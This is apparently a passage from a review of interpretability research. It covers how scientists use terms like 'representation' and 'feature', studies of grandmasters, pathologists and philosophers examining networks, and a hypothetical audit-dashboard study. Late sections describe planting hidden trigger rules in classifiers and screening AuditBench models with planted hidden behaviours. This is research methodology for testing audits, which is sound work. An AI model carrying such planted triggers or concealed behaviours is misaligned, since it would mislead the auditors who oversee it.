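The results tentatively supported some of the hypotheses about differences between fields. All the respondents worked at one university, so a difference between, say, its geneticists and its ecologists could reflect local habits as well as their disciplines. The study is still a useful precedent for interpretability because it started from specific claims about what different groups mean by a term. Without such claims, researchers can almost always find some survey question on which two groups differ.

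In *Genes*, Stotz and Griffiths say they aim to map the variation in the concept, along with its causes and effects, rather than find the correct definition. Waters (2004) examined their project and asked what philosophers are doing when they analyse a concept, if not describing how scientists think. He used an older division of the philosophy of science into descriptive, critical and advisory tasks. A survey of interpretability researchers would mostly be descriptive. It could show that half of them use "feature" in one way and half in another, but it couldn't settle which half should change their usage.

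### What neuroscientists mean by "representation"

Favela and Machery ran a larger and more tightly controlled study of the term "representation", which interpretability researchers also use. They sent 14,338 recruitment emails, many of which university servers blocked, and advertised on blogs, mailing lists and social media. The survey was completed by 736 people, and after exclusions the analysis covered 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. The response rate was low, and people who care about the term were probably more likely to respond.

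Participants read four scenarios about an experiment that recorded brain activity while people looked at pictures, such as faces and houses. After each, they rated how strongly they agreed with six descriptions of the activity, from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). Three descriptions ("represents", "identifies" and "is about" the picture) treated the activity as standing for something, as a symbol does. Two ("responds to" and "processes" the picture) were purely causal. The sixth was that the activity "carries information" about the picture. In three of the scenarios, participants were randomly assigned to one of two versions.

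| What the scenario tested | Effect on "represents" |
|---|---|
| A single neuron or a whole brain area | No clear effect |
| A response to faces only, or to houses as well | Psychologists agreed more when it was faces only; the effect on neuroscientists was too small to be clear |
| A correlation alone, or also evidence that a wider network uses the response | No clear effect |
| One response to a house in an area that responds to faces (a single version) | Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to deny that the area misrepresents the house |

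Across the first three scenarios, neuroscientists and psychologists accepted the causal descriptions of the activity and the statement that it "carries information", but on average they neither agreed nor disagreed that it represented the picture. Yet when the same survey asked whether cognition involves representations, an overwhelming majority in all three disciplines answered yes.

The disciplines differed very little in the first three scenarios, where discipline accounted for 0.2% to 0.3% of the variation in ratings and the choice of description accounted for about 20%. Philosophers differed more in the fourth scenario, where they were less reluctant to describe the response to the house as an error. Most philosophers who work on representation hold that something is a representation only if it could misrepresent. On this view, smoke carries information about fire but doesn't represent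 it, because it can't misrepresent it.

Favela and Machery tentatively conclude that the concept is imprecise and that scientists should either reform it or stop using it. However, participants who neither agreed nor disagreed may have had a precise concept but thought the scenario left out something important. The third scenario provides some evidence against this possibility. Half of the participants were told that the response correlated perfectly with faces and contributed to a wider network for recognising them, but they were no more willing than the others to call it a representation. In a commentary, Richmond (2023) praises the experiments as a methodological advance but argues that the design doesn't suit the goal and that the conclusion rests on an implausible assumption about scientific concepts.

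Favela and Machery also go too far in saying that psychologists appear to treat specificity, meaning a response to only one kind of thing, as necessary for representation. Specificity raised psychologists' agreement slightly (d = 0.3), which shows that it counts in favour of the word "representation". If it were necessary, they should have rejected the word outright whenever the area also responded to houses. Even when the response was perfectly specific, they remained uncertain on average.

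The small differences between disciplines show why agreement between groups needs to be compared with agreement within them. Two groups can have the same average because their members share a concept, or because each group contains people who are unsure or who disagree. Favela and Machery checked for one version of this problem, a split between participants who strongly agreed and those who strongly disagreed, and didn't find it. Their sample was too small to compare subfields, such as molecular and systems neuroscience.

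Vilarroya (2017), in *Neural Representation*, had already surveyed authors in two areas of neuroscience. He hoped that the way scientists use the term would yield criteria for separating genuine neural representations from doubtful ones. If scientists are as uncertain as the later study suggests, their usage may be too inconsistent for this.

### "Mechanistic"

Interpretability researchers have similar problems with their own vocabulary, beginning with the name of the subfield that studies networks' internals. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability". The narrow technical meaning covers only work that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, and the broad one covers any description of a network's internals. There are also two cultural meanings, a narrow one for work by a particular community of researchers and a broad one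 for all interpretability research. The same work can therefore be mechanistic in one sense and not in another:

| Example | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a feature off to see whether the classifier's label changes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Collecting the texts that activate a feature most | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explaining a census model's predictions with SHAP | No | No | Yes |

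There is no column for the narrow cultural meaning because whether a paper fits it depends on who did the work. Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to the mechanistic community if its lead authors entered the field through that community or the associated AI alignment community, and to the older community if its authors have close ties to interpretability research in natural language processing.

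Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from the heat maps of important pixels that dominated interpretability in computer vision. When he and others moved on to language models, another community was already studying the internals of such models but rarely used his term. Since then, some researchers have proposed a stricter meaning that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads, the much-studied pair of attention heads that continue patterns in a prompt, wouldn't qualify because they explain only part of the path.

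Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that people use the term inconsistently. In their own review, they use it in a technical sense to mean the study of the mechanisms that let networks generalise. This is sensible for one document, but readers may still understand the term differently. Saphra and Wiegreffe's evidence comes from publications and the field's history, so it shows that the four meanings are in use but not how many researchers hold each one.

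### "Feature" and "representation"

Even people who work on network internals have no agreed definition of "feature". In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) notes a recent complaint that machine-learning researchers use the word both for the vehicle, the thing in the network that represents something, and for the content, what it represents. For example, if an SAE finds a direction that represents the Space Shuttle, "feature" could refer to the direction (the vehicle) or the Space Shuttle (the content).

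People with identical mental models can give opposite answers if they mean different things by "feature". Suppose a study asks whether the Space Shuttle feature is present in a sentence about food that contains the word "shuttled". Someone who uses "feature" to mean the direction will say yes, because the direction's activation is above zero, while someone who uses it to mean the topic will say no, because nothing in the sentence is about a spacecraft. The study can avoid this problem by asking whether the direction's activation will be above zero.

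The term "representation" is used even more loosely. Yetman complains that in machine learning it can mean almost anything that causally links a network's input to its output. He proposes four conditions that together are sufficient for a system's internal state R to represent something, z. For the news classifier, R could be the activation along the shuttle direction, and z could be whether the article is about the Space Shuttle.

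- Information: R carries information about z.
- Exploitability: the system can use that information.
- Behaviour: using it enables the system to behave robustly with respect to z, which means that small changes in the circumstances don't disrupt the behaviour.
- Role: R is part of the mechanism that causes this behaviour.

The first condition has an exact definition. The mutual information between R and z is

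I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R|z)

where H(R) is the entropy of R, or the average surprise on learning its value, and H(R|z) is the average surprise that remains for someone who already knows z. If the two are unrelated, knowing z doesn't help and the result is zero. Anything above zero meets the condition, so it is very easy to meet. An activation that responded to the word "launch" would carry some information about the Space Shuttle, and also about product launches and missile tests.

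The other conditions make the definition much stricter. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. The map doesn't represent the ink, because the ink plays no part in how he uses the map to navigate. Similarly, a page of top examples is evidence that the shuttle direction meets the first condition, but not that it meets the last.

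A researcher who says a feature "represents" something on the basis of top examples alone means less by the word than Yetman does, though she isn't contradicting him, since he doesn't say whether his conditions are necessary. A reader who shares his standard would infer from her report that someone had tested the feature's effect on the classifier. Favela and Machery's third scenario suggests that this misunderstanding could easily happen, because evidence of use made no clear difference to whether neuroscientists called a response a representation.

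### A survey that interpretability still lacks

We found no survey that tests interpretability researchers in this way, though one may exist. The disagreements above come from papers, definitions and philosophical argument, and in practice researchers may use the words either more or less consistently than these sources suggest.

The gap would be fairly easy to fill by adapting Favela and Machery's scenarios. Everyone could read about the same direction in a language model, with randomly assigned groups told that one, two, three or all four of Yetman's conditions hold. The conditions would have to be added in order, because a system can't use information that isn't there. If agreement that the direction "represents" something were high after the first condition and rose no further, respondents would be using the loose sense. The fourth neuroscience scenario could be adapted by telling researchers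 that the shuttle direction responds to "shuttled" and asking whether the network has made an error or the direction never stood for the Space Shuttle.

For "mechanistic", the survey could describe the same experiment to all respondents but tell a random half that its authors came from AI alignment and the other half that its authors came from natural language processing. If the first group called the experiment mechanistic more often, respondents would be relying partly on the term's cultural meaning, even if they gave a technical definition when asked.

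## Domain experts examining what a network has learned

Domain experts, such as pathologists and chess grandmasters, know the subject a model deals with but may not know any machine learning. Interpretability researchers want to know what a unit does in the network, whereas domain experts looking at the same display want to know whether the unit corresponds to something real in their field, such as a pattern in tissue or a plan in a game.

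### One display, two questions

Suppose a network grades prostate biopsies, and the images that activate one feature most strongly all show the same smudge, left by the lab's slide processing. Turning the feature off changes the grades. An interpretability researcher would be satisfied, because she knows what the feature responds to and that the network uses it. A pathologist would object that the smudge has nothing to do with cancer. If the images that most activate another feature all show fused glands, a pattern pathologists already have a name for, the pathologist may be satisfied, but the researcher won't be satisfied until she has tested whether the grade depends on the feature.

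AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can still be predicted accurately from the network's activations. A chess player could reasonably conclude from this that the program had arrived at some of the same ideas as people, but not that it uses those ideas to choose moves.

In a company, different people often ask the two questions. Hong and colleagues sorted people involved in interpretability work into builders, who make a model, breakers, who look for its flaws, and consumers, who use its results. The practitioners they interviewed described interpretability partly as a comparison of mental models between people in these roles. They also said it helps colleagues trust each other as well as the model. A pathologist might be a breaker during development and a consumer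 afterwards, and in either role she may disagree with the builder about what the model is supposed to have learned.

However, the interviews are better evidence about model builders than about domain experts. Of the 22 practitioners, from 20 companies, 17 called themselves data scientists or machine-learning engineers, and only one had the job title of medical doctor.

### Searching AlphaZero for ideas that people lack

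Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked inside the network for chess concepts that people lack, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best chess players. Researchers usually look for concepts that people already have.

AlphaZero combines a network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. In any position, the search prefers one continuation and rates others lower. Schut and colleagues reasoned that if AlphaZero prefers a continuation because it furthers some concept, that concept should be more strongly present along it than along the alternatives. They represented a concept as a direction v in the activations and required that

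v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every move t, where z⁺ₜ is the list of activations along the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ the list along a worse one. They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. Worse continuations can branch off at different moves, so a single position supplies many such constraints. Among the directions that satisfied them all, the method favoured sparse ones, which involve few neurons.

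To find promising positions, the researchers compared two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength and kept the positions where the two versions chose different moves. Many of the resulting directions could still have been familiar ideas or fitted only one position, so the researchers then applied two filters.

The researchers first filtered the candidate concepts by teachability, which removed 97.6% of them. They took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than a fifth of a concept's example positions. They trained this "student" on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. The student learned a concept faster from the concept's own examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

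The second filter was novelty. The researchers collected the main directions along which activations vary in AlphaZero's games, did the same for grandmasters' games, and measured how well each set could reconstruct v:

novelty = (error using directions from human games) − (error using directions from AlphaZero's games)

They kept a concept only if this was positive no matter how many directions they used. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would have survived both filters.

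The novelty score compares games, so an idea that grandmasters know well but rarely have occasion to play could count as novel. The comparison also uses AlphaZero's own network to represent the human games. The score is still a reasonable way to choose which ideas to show a grandmaster, who can then judge whether they are new.

### Four grandmasters, before and after

All four participants were current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. In the first phase, they solved about four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles randomly between the first and third phases and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept or what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched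 AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

(The paper prints a gain of 6% for the fourth grandmaster, which would fit 7 of 16 rather than 7 of 15.)

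Performance rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, which the paper reports as statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. If eight gains, three ties and two losses produce a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts can't be much below 0.3. The average gain could still be more than two standard errors above zero, but the result is less certain than the paper suggests.

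In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moves it further, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour weakens the black king by drawing the pawn forward, and a few moves later AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop. According to Schut and colleagues, the sacrifice leaves White better if the pawn has advanced but losing if it hasn't. Anyone with a strong chess program can check this without looking inside AlphaZero. The player who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4, and called a similar idea in another puzzle useful but "not natural".

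### What a control group would have added

The grandmasters, unlike the AI student, had no control condition. Their scores could have risen because they learned the concepts, or because seeing a dozen or more of AlphaZero's solutions made them distrust the natural move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, along with differences in puzzle difficulty, but argue that players at this level already look for unobvious ideas and so are harder to prime. That is plausible, but the players missed three-quarters of AlphaZero's moves in the first phase, so they had room to become more suspicious of natural ones.

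A separate control group of world champions would be hard to recruit, but the researchers could have tested each grandmaster on a few concepts that they hadn't taught. If scores had risen just as much on these, the players would have learned something general about AlphaZero's style. However, the grandmasters would have had to solve more puzzles, and they were already spending a long time on each one.

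A second problem would remain even with a control group. The score measures how often a player predicts AlphaZero's move, which a player can do without having the concept v. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't immediately clear what the two puzzles they print for one concept have in common. The puzzles satisfied the grandmasters, who found the ideas "clever" and "very interesting", but an interpretability researcher would still want to test whether v leads AlphaZero to those moves, for example by altering the activations along v and seeing whether it chooses differently.

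### Pathologists searching for similar images

A pathologist who is unsure of a diagnosis may look for similar cases. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) presents SMILY, a tool for finding them. The pathologist submits an image of tissue, and SMILY returns images from past patients with their diagnoses. A network turns each image into 128 numbers, and SMILY treats images as similar if their numbers are close together.

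"Similar" means different things in different cases. Over several months, Cai and colleagues met three pathologists roughly every other week to find out what they needed. One wanted to point at a particular gland and say "that's the thing!" Other needs involved patterns that run through the whole image, which the pathologists described with words such as "sheets", "rosette" and "silky". These ideas are established in the field, or at least in the pathologists' heads, but the network had no special training in pathology, so nobody had taught it to separate them.

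SMILY offers three ways to refine a search. The user can crop the image to one region, pick out search results and ask for more like them, or move a slider for a concept such as fused glands. To make a slider, people first mark images that contain the concept. A simple classifier then finds the direction v in the 128 numbers that best separates these images from others. Moving the slider replaces the original query q with

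q′ = q + αv

where α depends on how far the user moves the slider, and SMILY then displays the images closest to q′. This resembles steering, but it changes the search query and leaves the network as it was.

In two evaluations with pathologists, the refinement tools made the images found more useful for diagnosis and increased the users' trust in the algorithm. The pathologists preferred SMILY to a conventional interface, and their diagnoses were no less accurate. This does not show that the diagnoses improved, so the extra trust may or may not have been deserved.

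Pathologists also used the tools for purposes other than refining searches, which is the more interesting result for the study of mental models. They tested how the algorithm worked, assessed how likely a diagnosis was, and distinguished the algorithm's errors from their own. For example, a pathologist who expects fused glands and doesn't find any in the results can move the slider up. She has reason to doubt her first impression if the new images have fused glands but look much less like her patient's tissue, and reason to doubt the slider if they still have no fused glands.

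Early users also wanted to know which part of a crop the network would process, since it accepts only certain proportions. Cai and colleagues therefore made SMILY outline that part in red. Without the outline, a pathologist could have faulted the network for missing a gland that was outside its input.

A slider can represent only what someone has marked examples of. It suits an expert who wants to know whether the network separates her categories, but it won't reveal a category she doesn't have. Schut and colleagues' method can find unfamiliar directions, but it doesn't describe them.

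### Comparing a model's confusions with a human hierarchy

Experts can't inspect every decision a model makes, so in *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2024) use a published hierarchy of concepts in place of an expert. They assume that a model tends to confuse things it represents as similar. If it has learned to group things as people do, it should confuse an apple with other fruit more often than with a motorcycle.

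The method starts from the probabilities that the model gives to its possible answers. It adds these up within each group of the hierarchy, so that the probability of "flower" is the sum for poppy, rose, tulip, orchid and sunflower. It then measures how spread out the probabilities are at each level by their entropy (H), or average surprise. The abstraction match is the drop in entropy on moving from the specific level to the general one:

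abstraction match = H(specific level) − H(general level)

averaged over the images. A large drop means that the model was mostly undecided between members of the same group.

Boggust and colleagues demonstrate this on a small image classifier and CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny pictures in 100 classes, which its makers arranged in 20 groups. For three of the pictures, the classifier's probabilities split roughly 60/20/20 between three classes, so a list of probabilities would make it look equally confused about each picture. The table gives each picture's match in bits, assuming an exact 60/20/20 split and that "shark" received the 60% in the second picture.

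| Classes that shared the probability | Groups they belong to | Entropy over classes | Entropy over groups | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three species of tree | Trees | 1.37 | 0 | 1.37 |
| Shark, whale and dolphin | Fish; aquatic mammals | 1.37 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Three unrelated things, including an elephant and a mushroom | Three different groups | 1.37 | 1.37 | 0 |

The classifier labelled the first picture a tree with high confidence. Its confusion over the third is harder to justify, though Boggust and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to associate elephants with mushrooms because both are grey. For sorting photographs of sea animals by appearance, the classifier's grouping may be better than the hierarchy's. The hierarchy separates sharks from whales for sound biological reasons, but the differences are hard to see in a picture 32 pixels wide.

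Across the whole test set, the classifier settled on a single class or a single group in nearly half of its decisions, but these accounted for only 18% of its mistakes. Most of its mistakes therefore crossed the boundaries between groups, and some of those boundaries are poor. CIFAR-100 requires exactly five classes in every group, so it splits vehicles arbitrarily between two groups. Confusing a vehicle in one group with a vehicle in the other lowers the match, although a person might well put them together.

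The method uses only the model's outputs, so it gives indirect evidence about what happens inside the model. It also reveals nothing when the model is confidently right, because there is no confusion to measure. For example, a classifier could confidently recognise every shark from the colour of the water, and the abstraction match would not show it.

### When the hierarchy is also on trial

Boggust and colleagues interviewed seven experts as they used the method. Three were language-model specialists, who looked at how specific a model's answers are. For one prompt, the right answer was "composer", and the model gave its probability to wrong answers such as "photographer". All of these answers were kinds of artist, a pattern that an ordinary benchmark would miss because it would only count an error. The specialists also noticed odd pairings, such as lawyer with painter, and suspected that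 these came from the training data, but hadn't yet checked.

The other four were medical coding experts, and they examined a dataset rather than a network. The dataset, MIMIC-III, is a set of real hospital records that researchers use to train coding models. Hospitals label each patient's stay with codes from the International Classification of Diseases, a hierarchy published by the World Health Organization. The experts compared the labels in MIMIC-III with how they thought coders should use the hierarchy. They were troubled by how often codes for "other" or "unspecified" conditions appeared together. One called this "a no, no", because a coder's job is to be as specific as possible.

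A model trained on these records might learn to overuse the vague codes. Its predictions would then match its training data but not the experts' judgments, so researchers would have to correct the labels before they could fix the network. The hierarchy was also partly responsible. The World Health Organization made the codes more specific in the next edition, which suggests that coders had sometimes lacked a suitable code.

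The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes, and the researchers didn't compare their method with any other. They say the method helps experts build a mental model of how a model will behave in future, but they didn't ask anyone to predict its behaviour. They are more careful about the hierarchy, noting that it represents collective, formal knowledge and that individual doctors organise diseases differently. A low match can therefore mean that the model differs from a textbook classification, even if it matches how the doctor using the tool organises diseases.

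### Thirteen philosophers and a language model

In these studies the researchers chose what the experts would examine. But Lincroft and colleagues let participants choose their own questions at a workshop they ran before designing PatchLens. The participants were 13 philosophy graduate students, none with a background in machine-learning research. They worked through a programming tutorial on the logit lens, which displays each layer's activations as the tokens they are closest to. They then applied it to an 8-billion-parameter language model.

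Nine of the ten who completed their exploration found signs of something interesting. One student wanted to know whether gender stereotypes appear in the middle layers and wrote the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly before the last layer predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot". Another student tried "roses are red" and saw fragments that nearly rhymed, some of them not English, before the final rhyme.

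The word "steward" is weak evidence that the model represented a stereotype and then suppressed it. The word is masculine, so it fits the pattern of the prompt only if it was the beginning of "stewardess". Even then, a single prompt can't show whether the model makes this association in general or whether the association affects its answer. The student would need to test many occupations, include prompts that run from women to men, and intervene on the middle layers. The student saw the difficulty and was unsure how to draw "firm conclusions about general trends in model behavior".

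The other participants had similar trouble. They could pose a question and write a prompt, but they struggled to turn these into an experiment. One produced so many variants that there were too many graphs to look at. Several volunteered that they wanted a way to intervene on the model, and one complained that the logit lens could "merely point to interesting behavior". Philosophers are trained to notice when evidence doesn't support a conclusion, which may be why they didn't claim more. The study didn't test this explanation, but a less cautious group might have claimed discoveries.

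The participants also had the wrong model in mind. They were familiar with chatbots, which have had extra training in answering people. The workshop used a base model without this training, which only continues text, so several participants doubted that the results applied to their questions. They were also confused to find that the model predicts a next token after every token of the prompt, not only after the last one. Discussion of this took up much of the session. A participant who didn't know this could easily have mistaken a prediction in the middle of the prompt for part of the model's answer.

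After the workshop, most participants said they understood more about how language models produce text, but some became more confident in explaining it and others less. Those whose confidence fell had been the most confident at the start. Lincroft and colleagues interpret the drop as recalibration rather than loss, because the same people were making competent observations. They may be right, and the drop resembles the one seen when people try to explain how a zip works. But calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy, and they didn't measure accuracy. The drop may also have occurred because people who start near the top of a scale have more room to move down than up.

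Several participants declined to give an opinion of interpretability techniques or said they trusted the logit lens because of their conversations with the organisers. That is a sensible reason to trust a tool in a workshop, but it won't help anyone who uses the tool alone. In a later pilot of PatchLens with ten other philosophy students, two lost confidence in the tool after a space at the end of a prompt produced misleading output. They were right to be suspicious, because the output was caused by a bug, which the researchers fixed.

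Some of the same researchers later set out to interview specialists. Northeastern University's *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (3 November 2025) invites interpretability researchers, interdisciplinary researchers and researchers from other domains to interviews of 15 to 30 minutes. The interviews cover their experience of mechanistic interpretability, their difficulties with it and what they would use it for. Such interviews could show whether the groups want different things from the same techniques, but they are less suited to testing anyone's mental model.

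### Is the network wrong, or does the expert lack the concept?

When an expert says that a feature corresponds to nothing in the field, the network may have learned something useless or false, but Schut and colleagues' work suggests that it may instead have found something for which the field has no concept. They argue that because words are tied to ideas people already have, any description in ordinary language will make a new idea sound like an old one, and a new concept may therefore need a new word.

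This argument is reasonable up to a point, but a developer could use it to defend almost any feature. The developer of a biopsy network could say that the smudge feature is a sign of cancer that pathologists haven't yet learned to appreciate. There are also more ordinary explanations to rule out first. The tool may have created the feature, as when SAEs produced describable features from networks with random weights. Or the expert may know the concept but not have recognised it from six cropped examples. A researcher could check the second explanation by showing more examples to several experts and asking each to sort and name them. If they sort the examples the same way and give the same name, they already had a word for the concept.

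If neither explanation fits, the two main readings lead to different predictions:

| Test | The network has learned something false | The experts lack the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Try the feature on data from another source, such as a different hospital | It no longer goes with the disease | It still goes with the disease |
| Compare it with an outcome that came from neither the network nor the experts | It adds nothing to what experts already predict | It improves their predictions |
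| Teach some experts with its examples and others with random ones | The first group predicts the network better, but not the outcome | The first group predicts both better |

No single test is decisive. The same smudge may appear at two hospitals that use the same equipment, and a genuine sign of disease may be too rare at the second hospital to detect. The last test is the most informative about mental models because it separates learning how the network behaves from learning something true about the field. For example, an expert could become very good at predicting a network that relies on smudges.

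The AlphaZero study comes closest to the last test, though it lacked the group taught with random examples and scored players only on their agreement with AlphaZero. Scoring by agreement is less of a problem in chess than elsewhere, because AlphaZero plays better than any human and its moves are usually good. It would be dangerous in pathology, where agreement with the network could mean that doctors had adopted its mistakes. A chess program can also assess a sacrifice in seconds, whereas the course of a patient's cancer may take years to become clear, and treatment changes that course.

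Lacking a word for a pattern is a smaller obstacle than lacking the concept. The grandmasters worked from unlabeled examples, and SMILY's users could search for more images like the ones they had picked without saying what those images had in common. If pathologists found that such a set of images predicted how patients fared, they could name the pattern afterwards, as someone must have done with "rosette".

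## A worked study plan for an audit dashboard

The studies described so far have different weaknesses, and a single study could avoid many of them. The study planned here and its results are hypothetical. It tests a dashboard of SAE features for a classifier that reads short biographies and labels each person a nurse or a professor. The participants are 16 interpretability researchers and 16 recruiters, who are included because a recruitment company might use a similar classifier to sort applications.

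### The claim

The experimenters test the claim that people predict the classifier's labels for new biographies more accurately after 20 minutes with the dashboard than after 20 minutes with a plain page. This replaces the claim that "the dashboard helps people understand the classifier", which is too vague to test.

The plain page lists biographies with the classifier's labels and has a box for trying out new text. The dashboard has all of this plus feature pages. Each one shows a machine-written label, the strongest examples, a bar for how strongly the feature responds, and a number for how much the classifier's output changes when the feature is turned off. The plain page needs the text box because trying out new text is a strong alternative to inspecting features. In the AuditBench audits by Sheshadri and colleagues, the tools that did best did not use the model's internals.

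### Why gender would be a bad choice of fault

The dashboard's design follows an experiment in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). The researchers trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses only, so it could classify every training example correctly from gender alone. On a balanced set, with men and women in both professions, it got the profession right 61.9% of the time, and its answers matched gender 87.4% of the time. The researchers then read the pages of 67 SAE features and turned off the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and the match with gender fell to 54.0%, where chance would give 50%.

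This is good evidence that people's judgments of feature pages can improve a classifier. But the researchers set up the gender problem themselves, and anyone auditing a classifier of nurses and professors would suspect gender before opening a tool. Researchers may also recognise the dataset, because *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still uses it and again relies on gender features picked by hand.

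The new classifier therefore learns from balanced biographies. It also needs fewer SAEs. The original experiment used them at many places in the language model, but *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) reports that a single SAE of a newer type can do well on the same kind of task.

### Planting faults that nobody can guess

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted arbitrary rules in text classifiers to test methods that highlight important words. Two of their types of rule suit this study:

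- City fault: when a biography mentions both Denver and Portland, the label is "nurse" if Denver comes first and "professor" if Portland does. One city alone means nothing.
- Weekday fault: when a biography mentions a newsletter, "Tuesday" means nurse and "Thursday" means professor. Without the newsletter, the days mean nothing.

To plant the city fault, the experimenters copy some real biographies, insert the two cities in a random order, and label each copy by the rule, whatever the person's profession. Bastings and colleagues enlarged their datasets by 20% this way. They also inserted single words from a rule into ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that neither word alone predicted the label. They mostly used invented tokens, but real words work too if no original example breaks the rule.

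Each faulty network has a clean twin. The twin's training data contain the same inserted words but keep the correct labels, so signs of retraining don't reveal which network is faulty.

Before recruiting anyone, the experimenters check that the faulty network learned the planted rule. On biographies where only the rule predicts the label, the faulty network should be right almost every time and its twin about half the time. The classifiers that Bastings and colleagues altered scored at least 99.7% on such texts, while unaltered ones scored 50%. On ordinary texts, the altered classifiers lost 0.6 percentage points of accuracy or less on average, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the faults.

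This check matters because planting can fail. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a screening of 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than an ordinary model, with the lower bound of the 95% interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Only seven models passed, so an auditor who found nothing wrong with one of the other six might have been right.

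The experimenters also need to know whether the dashboard can reveal the fault, and Bastings and colleagues offer two measures of this. Suppose the dashboard ranks the words in a biography by their effect on the label. Precision at k is the share of the top k words that belong to the planted rule, where k is the number of words in the rule. If the rule's two words, Denver and Portland, rank first and ninth, precision at 2 is 0.5. The second measure is how far down the list a user must read to find every word in the rule, which here is nine places. The experimenters can average both measures over many biographies to judge when a failure to find the fault may be due to the dashboard rather than the user.

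### A session, step by step

Each participant audits four networks over two days, two with the dashboard and two with the plain page. The experimenters say that any number of the four could be faulty. Every audit takes about 40 minutes and has the same steps:

1. The participant reads ten biographies with the classifier's labels, then predicts the labels of four others and gives a probability for each.
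2. She explores the network for 20 minutes, thinking aloud without explaining herself.
3. She predicts the labels of eight new biographies, again with probabilities. She also writes a short account of how the classifier decides and gives the probability that it has a fault.
4. The experimenters reveal the classifier's eight labels.
5. She revises her account.
6. She predicts the labels of four more biographies.

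The main result is accuracy in step 3. Step 1 shows how much participants could guess without either tool. If they already predict the effects of the city fault in step 1, the fault was too easy.

The test items in step 3 are biographies, and the classifier gets half of them wrong, as in Hase and Bansal's experiment. For the clean networks, the experimenters have to search for ordinary mistakes.

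After each prediction in step 3, participants who have used the dashboard also say which label they would expect from the dashboard alone. Their answers distinguish people who misread the dashboard from people who read it correctly but didn't believe it. The question comes second so that it can't influence the prediction.

### One participant's scoring sheet

The sheet below belongs to an invented researcher who used the dashboard on the network with the city fault. The dashboard labeled one feature "Denver" and showed it as having the largest effect of any feature, pushing the network towards "nurse". This is misleading because Denver has that effect only when Portland comes later. Beforehand, two people who had seen only the dashboard worked out which label the dashboard implied for each biography.

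| Biography | Dashboard implies | Her reading of the dashboard | Her prediction | Classifier's label | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ward nurse, no city | Nurse | Nurse | Nurse | Nurse | Right |
| 2. Nurse with three degrees, no city | Nurse | Professor | Professor | Nurse | Misread the dashboard |
| 3. Professor, Denver only | Nurse | Nurse | Nurse | Professor | Inherited the dashboard's error |
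| 4. Professor, no city | Professor | Professor | Professor | Professor | Right |
| 5. Professor, Denver then Portland | Nurse | Nurse | Nurse | Nurse | Right |
| 6. Much-published professor, Denver then Portland | Nurse | Nurse | Professor | Nurse | Disbelieved a correct display |
| 7. Ward nurse, Portland then Denver | Nurse | Nurse | Nurse | Professor | Inherited the dashboard's error |
| 8. Research nurse, Portland then Denver | Nurse | Nurse | Professor | Professor | Right to disbelieve the dashboard |

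She was right about four of the eight, which is no better than guessing. Only one of her four errors came from misreading the dashboard. On biography 2, she thought the long bar on the "academic degrees" page meant a large effect on the label, although the number beside it was close to zero. A clearer page or a better tutorial could fix that, but neither would have helped with biographies 3 and 7, where she read the dashboard correctly but the dashboard was wrong.

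Without the extra question, her errors on biographies 2 and 6 would look alike, since she disagreed with a correct display both times. The recording explains the error on biography 6, where she said that a single city couldn't outweigh so many publications. The same reasoning gave her the right answer for biography 8, where the publications didn't affect the classifier's label.

After the reveal, she writes that the classifier gives the wrong label whenever both cities appear. This fits all eight results, but it isn't the rule. Step 6 therefore needs biographies on which the two explanations disagree:

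| New biography | Her revised account predicts | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse, Denver then Portland | Professor | Nurse |
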